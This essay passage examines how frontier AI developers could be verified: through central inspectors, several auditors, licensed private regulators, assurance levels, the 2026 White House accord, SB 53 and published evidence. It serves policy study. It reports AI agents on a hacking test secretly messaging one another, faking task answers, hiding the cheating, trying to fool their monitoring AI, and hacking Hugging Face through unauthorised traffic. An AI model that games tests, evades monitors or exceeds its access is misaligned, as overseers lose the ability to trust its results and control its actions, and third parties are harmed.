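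A compute limit could work in much the same way. An inspector could sample jobs from a developer's logs and compare them with the hardware's usage records, without knowing why the researchers thought an experiment was worth running.

However, the comparison is weaker for rare events. If one loan in 10,000 were fraudulent, a sample of 200 would include it only 2 percent of the time. One bad loan rarely causes a bank to fail, but one secret training run might be what an AI inspector most needed to find. A sample also can't include a loan that the bank left off its books. The AI inspector would need complete records of large training runs and an independent way to detect any missing from those records.

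Bank examiners may also have to make harder judgements, such as whether a borrower who is paying today will still be paying next year. That is more like judging whether a model is safe to use inside a company, and it takes some of the bank manager's skill. An examiner who has seen many banks' loan books may have developed that skill, and may recognise problems that are new to the manager. That adds to the case for a body that inspects every developer.

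### What prices leave out

Hayek asked which system would make fuller use of the knowledge people already had. His answer depended on prices, and verification has no equivalent to them.

The price of tin reflects how much its users want it, but not the damage a smelter's fumes do to the neighbours, unless the law makes the smelter pay. Similarly, the price of access to an AI model depends on what customers will pay and what the chips cost, and contains little information about the chance that someone will use the model to attack third parties. Legal liability could bring some of that risk into the price, but a court or an insurer would first have to find out what the developer had done, which again requires verification. The damages from a catastrophe could also far exceed what the company could pay.

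*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) discusses work by the economists Bowles, Kirman and Sethi, who treat Hayek's market as an algorithm rather than a proof of laissez-faire. In their view, how well the market handles information depends on the institutions around it, the competition and the type of knowledge. If they are right, evidence that a central body knows too little does not establish that several smaller bodies would know more. Some proposals that cite Hayek would create competition between private overseers, but any advantages of such a market would have to come from its design.

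### Who knows which limits matter

A Hayekian could accept the point about the bank examiner and reply that someone first has to choose the limits. Deciding which limits matter may require dispersed knowledge, even though checking them does not.

Another example is Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its long-term bonds. Capital rules let the bank leave most of those losses out of its regulatory capital, so an examiner could confirm that it met its capital requirement and be wrongly reassured. In its own review, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not made it fix the known ones quickly enough. The case only partly supports Hayek's argument, because the losses were in the bank's published accounts and most of its depositors missed the danger too.

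In his Nobel lecture, Hayek criticised economists for treating factors as important because they could be measured. Limits on training compute are open to the same criticism, since part of their appeal is that compute is easy to measure. As developers learn to do more with the same compute, every company could stay within its limit while the danger grew. The first person to notice might be a researcher at one of the labs or a security engineer at a hospital. A central body could consult such people only if it knew whom to ask.

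This reply is strong against detailed limits that officials write far in advance, but weaker against broad rules. *The Knowledge Problem and AI Governance*, an essay on the Pentagon's demand in early 2026 that Anthropic drop its own restrictions on military use of its models, makes the same distinction. It reads Hayek as allowing the state to set general rules and ban especially dangerous uses, but not to overrule the technical judgement of the people who know a model best. It also warns that deferring to companies for this reason would leave them with too much unchecked power.

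A broad rule only moves the difficulty to whoever applies it, though. If the law forbids "unacceptable risk", they have to decide what is unacceptable, and they need much of the knowledge that the legislators lacked. The Hayekian argument therefore applies mostly to who sets and interprets the standard, and gives much less reason to divide up the gathering of evidence.

### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

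In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the managers of two of its cafés. Either headquarters or the local manager can own each café. Nobody can write a contract that covers every eventuality, so ownership affects how much effort people make in advance. A manager who owns her café still has something to fall back on if talks with headquarters fail.

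The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is at least 1 and measures how much more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is between 0 and 1 and measures how much that effort is worth when the manager works alone with her own café, as a fraction of its worth when she works alongside headquarters.

The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each of them their average contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined. For a manager, this gives a weight of 1/6 to what she could produce with headquarters but without the other manager, and a weight of 1/2 to what she could produce alone. Central ownership multiplies the value of the partnership by λ but removes her ability to work alone. It therefore gives her a stronger incentive when:

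λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive under central ownership, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. If α is 0.2, for example, coordination has to raise the value of effort by more than 60 percent.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's objection. They suppose that a café is useless without knowledge that only its manager can hold, such as a feel for the neighbourhood's tastes. When headquarters bargains with one manager, owning the other café no longer brings any gain from coordination, because the knowledge needed to run it is missing. Central ownership still takes away the manager's fallback, so local ownership always produces more.

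AI could reverse this result in two ways. It could turn the manager's knowledge into records, such as sales data or the weights of a trained model, which headquarters can own along with the café. The condition λ > 1 + 3α then applies again. AI could also increase the number of cafés that headquarters can handle. With N similar managers and the capacity to process K cafés, central ownership is better when:

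λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, λ would have to exceed about 6.2 if headquarters could process two of the cafés, and about 1.24 if it could process all ten.

The supporting evidence comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. These cases show that firms can centralise routine decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI may do worse in rare situations with little data, and that local decisions may be better in times of turbulence and innovation, both of which are common in frontier AI development.

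The model is about ownership, and a verifier would not own or direct the labs, so only its account of how knowledge moves is relevant to verification. That account fits AI companies unusually well in one respect, because AI agents now write much of their code and leave logs of their work, whereas a human researcher's thinking leaves no such record. A verifier could use other AI models to read those logs. But Walmart owned the tills that sent it sales data, whereas a regulator needs a legal right to a company's logs, and the company usually decides what to log. The model also omits the possibility that a manager falsifies the sales figures.

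Even when AI turns knowledge into records, those records need not go to a central body. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that if information held at headquarters becomes easier to transfer, local managers may be able to take over decisions they could not make before. *Hivemind* (2026) proposes a system in which employees' AI agents exchange tacit knowledge directly, relying on trust between pairs of users rather than a central administrator. Its proof of concept so far shows that the protocol can work as designed, but not that people would share more. If the system works in practice, similar tools might help several auditors pool what they learn.

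### Whether computing power was ever the obstacle

Critics of this view reply that Hayek's problem was not a shortage of computing power. Hayek himself said in 1974 that computers could easily derive a prediction once someone had supplied the particular facts, and that the real difficulty was finding out those facts. The Cosmos Institute adds that every dataset reflects an earlier decision about what to record. A bank might keep the transcript of a meeting and the outcome of the loan, but no record of the handshake. An AI developer's logs might show that a researcher repeated a test, but not that she did so because the first result felt wrong.

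Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes information, which AI is good at collecting, from contextual knowledge, which people form only by acting in a particular situation. He also argues that planning works inside a company only because outside markets supply it with prices. If so, Walmart's success is weak evidence that a government could plan an economy. That success is still relevant to verification, because an inspector does not need to set prices.

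Arguments from tacit knowledge can also be too easy to make. *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational* concedes that tacit knowledge may be a "god of the gaps", which retreats whenever AI masters another skill people thought was beyond it. Polanyi believed that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill, and cars now drive themselves. They learned largely from examples, so Polanyi may have been right about theory, but a machine can evidently acquire a skill that nobody has managed to write down.

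The Cosmos Institute is more persuasive about knowledge that does not exist yet, which no central computer could collect in advance. Sony's surveys repeatedly found no demand for a tape player that could not record, and the company learned otherwise only by launching the Walkman in 1979. The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate, likewise reads Hayek as arguing that markets create new signals as well as process existing ones.

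The dispersal of knowledge matters less for verification than for planning, because a verifier mostly examines what a company has already done. It matters more when setting limits on models that nobody has built. People may discover what a new model makes possible only by using it, and until then its developer and any private auditor could know as little as a government agency.

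## The case for several independent auditors and overseers

Several overseers could specialise in different risks, compete to find better tests and catch one another's mistakes, even if each might know no more than one central body would. In November 2026, governments agreed in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks of frontier models alone. That claim is about managing risk in general, so advocates of dividing up verification also have to show that extra overseers would find things a single one would miss.

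### Polycentric governance

The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom developed the theory of polycentric governance, in which several partly independent authorities with overlapping remits share oversight. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren applied the idea to American cities. Reformers wanted to merge the many small governments in each metropolitan area, which they saw as wasteful duplication. The three men replied that different public services work best at different scales. A small town can look after its own parks but can't control air pollution that drifts in from elsewhere.

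In the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her students compared small suburban police forces around Indianapolis with the city's large department in similar neighbourhoods. Residents generally reported better service from the small forces. Later studies of many more cities supported a mixture of small forces for patrols and a few larger bodies for services such as crime laboratories. AI oversight could be divided in a similar way, with one government body running the tests that depend on classified information and several private auditors examining how companies make decisions.

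Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) is about communities that share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In some of these systems, farmers take turns drawing water from a canal. The farmer whose turn is ending wants to keep the water longer, but the next farmer is waiting and wants to start early. They can watch each other with almost no effort, so the community needs few paid inspectors.

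AI companies have a similar reason to watch their rivals, because each wants to know whether the others have really slowed down. But they can't see into one another's data centres, so someone else has to check on their behalf. Ostrom's communities could also try a rule, see it fail and change it. Learning this way is riskier with AI if a single failure could be catastrophic.

Sharing the work among several auditors also has drawbacks. Each additional auditor with deep access increases the risk that model weights or trade secrets will leak, and Brundage and colleagues note that companies may worry about information reaching their rivals through a shared auditor. Bodies with overlapping responsibilities can also miss checks if each assumes that another has done them.

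### What each party could do alone

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, apply polycentric governance to frontier AI. They observe that different parties have the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and that nothing connects them. Instead of designing a complete regime, they look for steps that each party could take without waiting for the others:

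- A laboratory could publish the names of the people who can stop a training run or a release. It could also keep a register of major decisions, recording whether anyone challenged them and whether the challenge changed anything.
- Governments could make answers to such questions a condition of buying AI systems, and legislatures could attach the same condition to military budgets. Officials could classify the contents of a decision record but would still have to acknowledge that it existed.
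- Investors could ask the companies they own who can stop a release, publish a list of those that answered, and vote their shares accordingly.
- Buyers such as hospitals and banks could question suppliers before signing a contract, and appoint someone with the power to overrule the system.

Laboratories could also publish how long each new generation of model took to build and how long outside reviewers with full access needed to finish a review whose scope was fixed beforehand. If review time grew relative to building time, checking might be falling behind. The test incidents at OpenAI show why this matters, because engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that the two durations do not measure safety, since a long review can still be a bad one.

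None of these steps needs a treaty, but most of them would produce answers that nobody has verified. A hospital could ask a developer which person can stop a dangerous release, but it could not find out whether that person had ever been overruled. Pressure from buyers and investors is therefore useful mainly when someone with inside access has checked the answers. Investors may also prefer speed to caution. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the first laboratory to publish will bear the burden and gain nothing unless customers and owners reward it. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

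Before the Federal Reserve existed, New York's competing banks supervised one another through a clearing house, which inspected members rumoured to be in trouble. It published its findings and could suspend or expel a bank that failed the inspection. Expulsion was a serious penalty because banks relied on the clearing house to settle payments with one another. AI companies do not depend on any comparable association, although most of them depend on the same few suppliers of chips.

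### Licensed private verifiers

A more formal way to divide the work is a regulatory market, in which government licenses private companies or nonprofits to do the detailed regulating. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea for AI in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It works roughly like this:

1. Government sets the outcomes it wants. For self-driving cars, this might be a maximum rate of accidents.
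2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve those outcomes.
3. Each AI developer has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The regulator writes detailed requirements, inspects the developer and acts on any breaches.
5. Government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

Officials would not need to know the best way to test a model, which partly answers Hayek's objection to central rule-making. Several regulators could try different methods, and a developer could leave a regulator whose requirements were expensive and pointless. But it could also leave one it found too strict, so the scheme depends heavily on the fifth step.

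California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed voluntary certification of AI developers' products. As introduced, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify them. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The bill did not pass in 2025.

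Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a similar exchange and credits Hadfield and Clark with the underlying idea. Developers could opt in to oversight by a government-authorised private body. If the body confirmed that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be shielded from tort liability (civil claims for harm) when customers misused its models. Government could authorise any number of these bodies.

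Ball gives three reasons to prefer several independent overseers to a single regulator. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and other well-organised groups, and a single agency would give them one place to lobby for rules that hold the technology back, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review an AI system's work. Congress may also underfund an agency it supports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls on AI chips, which both parties support, but Ball reports that it lacks the money to do so properly and relies on outdated computer systems. Companies might also be more willing to share sensitive information with a neutral private body than with an agency that could use it against them.

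Lobbying is much more of a problem for whoever writes the rules than for whoever checks whether a company followed them. Underfunding would also affect the office that licenses and monitors the private bodies, and poor verifiers could keep their licences if Congress gave that office too little money. Ball acknowledges that the American and British AI safety institutes hired able staff, so he doesn't count recruitment as a problem unique to government.

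Catastrophes are a harder problem for any scheme based on outcomes, because they are too rare to count. If five frontier developers each had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, government would expect to see one every 20 years, which is too few to tell a good verifier from a bad one. It would have to use a substitute measure, such as the share of simulated attacks that a model's safeguards block. Whoever chose which attacks to simulate would need much of the technical knowledge that the scheme was meant to leave to the private regulators.

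The liability protection also removes one overseer, the courts, in exchange for another. Courts are among the few bodies that can now compel a developer to hand over its records, and a person harmed by a customer's misuse of a model could no longer use a lawsuit to obtain them. If participation is voluntary, the most reckless developer can stay out. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by requiring the largest developers to retain a licensed verifier.

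### Auditing whole companies

Ball also thinks overseers should regulate companies rather than individual models, because developers now update their models almost every week. Brundage and colleagues, including Ball, take the same view of auditing. They warn that an auditor can be right about the thing it examined and still be wrong about the company. For example, the public version of a model may have good safeguards while employees use a version with fewer restrictions. A company might loosen a filter a week after the auditor tested it. Or its public product might be secure while its model weights are easy to steal, and a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards.

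One proposal is to audit an AI company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together. A lead auditor would coordinate specialists in fields such as security and biology. Different parts of the company would need checking at different intervals. Auditors might review its safety culture annually, each new release would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor the settings that change from day to day.

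The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit supports. Each level adds to the access of the one below.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit can support | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | There were no glaring problems in one system | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
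| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training logs; compute records; past incidents; interviews across the company | The company's claims hold in the areas examined, on direct evidence | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | The conclusion is very likely true, and there were no large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
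| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections; destructive tests of sample chips | The conclusion holds even if a well-resourced company is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest this second group could include any company that, in the past year, had produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if significant investment began soon. METR had some of the access that AAL-2 requires during its 11 weeks at Anthropic, but it was studying the speed of research and did not audit the whole company.

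An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though these estimates are very uncertain. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for companies that spend billions on training, so the shortage of qualified auditors and the companies' reluctance to share secrets are probably bigger obstacles than cost.

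This design becomes more centralised at the higher levels. A lead auditor who has to understand the whole company needs to see nearly everything, which makes the auditor a small central body for that company. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could also inspect the audit. At AAL-4, the auditors would probably need government involvement to get national security information and enforce their findings. Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards.

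### The White House accord

American companies have so far agreed to something much weaker. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the company's president, for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

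The two-page document commits each company to four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also have to ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
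3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The third layer obliges each company to "partner with" an auditor, according to the text reproduced in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. It gives nobody else a say in which auditor, so in practice the company chooses. The text does not specify how much access the auditor gets, and a three-week review at AAL-1 would apparently be enough. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

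The standard is also weak, because an auditor who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" compares them with the company's own intentions. If a company intended its monitoring software to review 1 percent of its AI agents' actions, and the software did so, the auditor could report that the control worked. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, so they may eventually write a more demanding standard, though they would still be writing it themselves.

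The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it morally binding, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the measures into law "over time", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The promises might still have some legal force, because the FTC could argue that a company deceived its customers by publicly promising an audit and not getting one, though nobody has tested that argument.

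In December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same date. The companies could therefore hire auditors a month before the standards they are supposed to check against are due, and the auditors have no deadline to finish.

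Some of the criticism comes from auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for rules that stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for firms that would benefit from strict rules on who can do this work. But they are right that the accord does not say what qualifies someone as an auditor, and a company could buy a cheap, undemanding review without breaking its commitments.

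### When another auditor helps

The accord calls for one external auditor per company. How much a second or third would add depends on how often the auditors would make the same mistakes.

Suppose a company has broken a safety commitment, and each of three auditors has a 50 percent chance of noticing. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. A fourth such auditor would halve that to 6.25 percent.

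Now suppose that all three auditors rely on the same documents, which the company prepared. Half of all violations leave a trace in those documents, which every auditor notices, and the other half leave none. Each auditor still catches half of the violations, but because they all catch the same half, together they miss 50 percent, as one auditor would. Adding more auditors who rely on the same documents would not lower that figure.

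Most real groups of auditors would be somewhere in between. If the three depended on the same documents in half of all cases and worked independently in the rest, they would miss 31.25 percent of violations. Two fully independent auditors would miss only 25 percent, and the partly dependent group would miss more than that however many auditors joined it.

Specialists can do better still. Suppose half of all violations involve compute limits and half involve safety procedures. If one auditor catches all of the first kind and none of the second, and another does the reverse, together they catch every violation, although each alone would miss half. This is the ideal case for dividing up the work, but both auditors would miss a violation that fell outside their specialisms.

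Auditors can share a weakness even when they work for different organisations. They might use the same published tests, which a developer could have trained its model to pass, or the same AI model to read a company's logs. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, so three such audits could all repeat one false statement. Brundage and colleagues' estimates put the total cost of those three audits between $900,000 and $1.8 million, which might pay for one audit at AAL-2. The AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the company's tests and interview its staff, and would probably learn more. Brundage and colleagues call for several teams with "no shared dependencies" only at AAL-4.

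A central agency could get some of the same benefit by running separate teams with different sources of information. NASA does something similar. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how a separate team, with its own managers and budget, checks software that astronauts' lives depend on. But teams inside one agency still answer to the same leadership, which might want a particular result or be too cautious to act. Separate organisations protect against that, provided they don't all depend on the same company for access.

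The benefit of extra auditors also depends on what happens when they disagree. In the independent case, three auditors catch 87.5 percent of violations only if one auditor's objection is enough. If a company needed only one auditor's approval and could try each in turn, 87.5 percent of violations would get through.

Letting any one auditor block a release also increases false alarms. If each of the three auditors wrongly reports a violation in 10 percent of the cases where there is none, at least one will do so in about 27 percent of those cases. Requiring two of the three to agree cuts false alarms to 2.8 percent, but the group then catches only 50 percent of real violations, no more than a single auditor would.

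One way around this is to let any auditor trigger a closer investigation and have someone else decide whether to stop the release. The FRONTIER Act takes roughly this approach. Several organisations would share the checking, but the Secretary of Commerce would decide how to respond to their findings.

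## The case for publishing the evidence

Under the FRONTIER Act, the public might never see the evidence behind a verifier's warning. Some researchers want companies and outside assessors to publish that evidence so that anyone with the necessary skills can examine the reasoning. These researchers think neither officials nor auditors should be the only judges of the evidence.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) calls this "evidence transparency" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra is a researcher at METR and co-wrote its investigation of how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Patel 2026, *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*). Cotra's essay gives her own views, not METR's, though METR does the kind of work she recommends.

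### Why Cotra puts evidence before verification

Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing when the risk is that people lose control of AI. A verifier needs a claim precise enough to be true or false, and companies rarely make such claims about this risk. They report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the model only to do well on those tests. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a more powerful model would try to escape human control. Cotra adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

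She wants common technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally, but argues that people cannot write good ones until they know how large the risk is now, what each company is doing about it and how well that works. She therefore thinks the field needs more evidence above all. She wants companies to publish much more of their own, and outside investigators to work like scientists, forming hypotheses about a risk and testing them. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could form their own view on the difficult questions of judgement.

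The Hugging Face case supports her argument. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were accidentally impossible. As Cotra told Patel, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments found a way to leave one another messages, and they sent 70,000. Within four hours they could fake the answer to any task, and they spent the next five days trying to hide the cheating. A verifier checking a list of OpenAI's safety claims might never have asked whether the agents could talk to each other.

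Her argument is weaker for claims about compute or waiting periods, which are already fairly precise. An inspector could check a limit on training compute while scientists were still arguing about how to measure alignment. So the lack of good evidence about loss of control is not a reason to postpone those checks.

### Who would use the evidence

Cotra expects publication to benefit three groups, including the companies' competitors. Researchers at AI companies already read their rivals' papers and risk reports to learn how those rivals train and monitor models, but these documents rarely contain enough detail to copy the methods. Sharing the details privately is socially and legally difficult, so good safety methods spread mainly through publication.

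Scientists outside the companies could also help set standards, whereas now they know too little about what happens inside to do so. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they have less to gain from rapid progress than the companies' employees do, so Cotra expects them to strike a different balance between safety and speed.

Third, publishing the evidence would let outsiders judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether the investigation was any good, and a company can get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Government could also rank licensed verifiers partly on their published methods, since catastrophes are too rare to rank them by results.

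Publication mainly lets more people judge the evidence. It does not give investigators access to a company that refuses it, and a scientist who finds a serious flaw in a risk report cannot stop the model's release. Cotra's plan therefore still needs someone to enforce the standards she hopes for.

### Total research transparency

*Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, presents the most extreme version of the idea. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI together and open their research to each other. Roughly, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. Model weights and customer data would stay secret.

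Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, argues that such transparency would make verification almost trivial, because outsiders could inspect the research themselves. Researchers at rival companies would have the expertise to spot a violation and a strong motive to report it. A company would also find it much harder to build a secret loyalty into a model that a government or army depended on.

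METR worked under very different conditions on its first Frontier Risk Report. Its staff had to show in advance how each question related to misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. They could ask whether any model reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies answered that none did, but they could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. When a wider circle of experts saw the material, they raised points that the group had missed.

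Cotra accepts that total transparency would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the United States' lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditing.

### What California's SB 53 makes public

California already requires some publication. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that break it, as Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, explained. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The main duties, from the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), are these:

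| Information | Who provides it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk | Large developers | Reviewed every year; major changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Report on a new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the time of release | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from models used internally | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
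| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | The same office |

The summaries and incident reports sent to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public learns least about the models that companies keep for themselves.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. The Hugging Face break-in didn't kill or injure anyone, and presumably caused far less than the $1 billion in damage that the Act counts as catastrophic. OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The agents did try to hide their cheating, but lawyers could dispute whether that made a catastrophe more likely.

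The Act does not require anyone to check what developers write. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, and it protects whistleblowers. But it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a company or test a model. A large developer has to state how far outside evaluators were involved in its risk assessments, but apparently does not have to involve any. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rated the volume of disclosure as strong, but found no dedicated regulator and no check on whether anyone had understood what the companies disclosed.

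Newer California laws do not close this gap. SB 813, which has since passed, creates a class of state-approved auditors, and another law will require AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to be audited (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to make recommendations on compulsory verification. Two months later the state proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the labs (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

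*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53 that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, defends the law's basic approach. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, which should give lawmakers a better basis for later rules. It then has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

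Singer and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its network of evaluators, make sure government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first two are about verification, so even supporters of "trust but verify" think the verification needs work. Some contributors have since joined organisations the law affects. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

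SB 53 has the same compute threshold as the FRONTIER Act, so it too probably leaves out most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. However, California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year and consider whether someone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

### Public tests alongside classified ones

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) proposes that CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), keep its classified evaluations but add a public set, starting with biodefence, child safety and ways of tracing AI-generated material. Engineers embedded with the labs' own teams would build the tests. Taylor helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 and now runs an AI company, Axiomatic AI, so he may have a commercial interest in how government tests AI.

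Federal agencies could refuse to buy an AI system unless it came with results from public tests and an account of what the testers checked, how they checked it and how uncertain the results were. NIST has validated cryptographic products in a similar way since 1995, and federal purchasing created a market for them. A purchasing rule would put pressure on developers without a new licensing law, but only on those that want to sell to the government. It would also give companies a standard they could read, unlike the unpublished federal framework.

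One objection to publishing tests is that they show an adversary what to evade. Taylor replies that cryptographers faced the same problem decades ago. The algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and people trust them partly because so many experts have tried to break them. But a test can lose its value when the model has studied it, whereas a good encryption algorithm stays secure because an attacker who studies it still lacks the secret key. The ExploitGym agents had read the published paper about their test and learned from it that another AI would check their transcripts for cheating. They then tried to work out how to fool that AI.

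Public and secret tests could still work well together. If a model answered 90 percent of the public questions correctly but only 60 percent of secret questions of the same difficulty, the gap would suggest that it had learned the public test rather than the underlying skill. CAISI could publish its methods and sample questions while keeping enough questions secret to make this comparison. It would also have to withhold biodefence questions that could help someone make a weapon.

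### What publication could give away

Publishing everything could help attackers as well as scientists. A full account of how a company monitors its agents would show a hacker, or a future model trained on the text, where the monitoring is weak. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as one reason for not publishing all of the company's safety information. The other is that some of it, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

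The commercial objection is partly self-serving, but a safety argument also supports it. Evidence that a company's research has sped up may reveal which methods sped it up, and rivals could use those methods to speed up their own. Anthropic made this argument for its redactions to METR's November report. Those redactions removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Cotra wants competitors to learn from one another, but they would learn about capabilities as well as safety unless someone could separate the two.

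Delaying publication works best when the danger passes. Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish the details once there is a fix. Trade secrets also lose value as rivals catch up. Instructions for making a pathogen would still be dangerous a year later, so waiting would not help. Delay also makes the evidence less useful for current decisions. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year. An incident it reviewed in February 2027 might not appear until the following January, and by then the company could have replaced the model involved.

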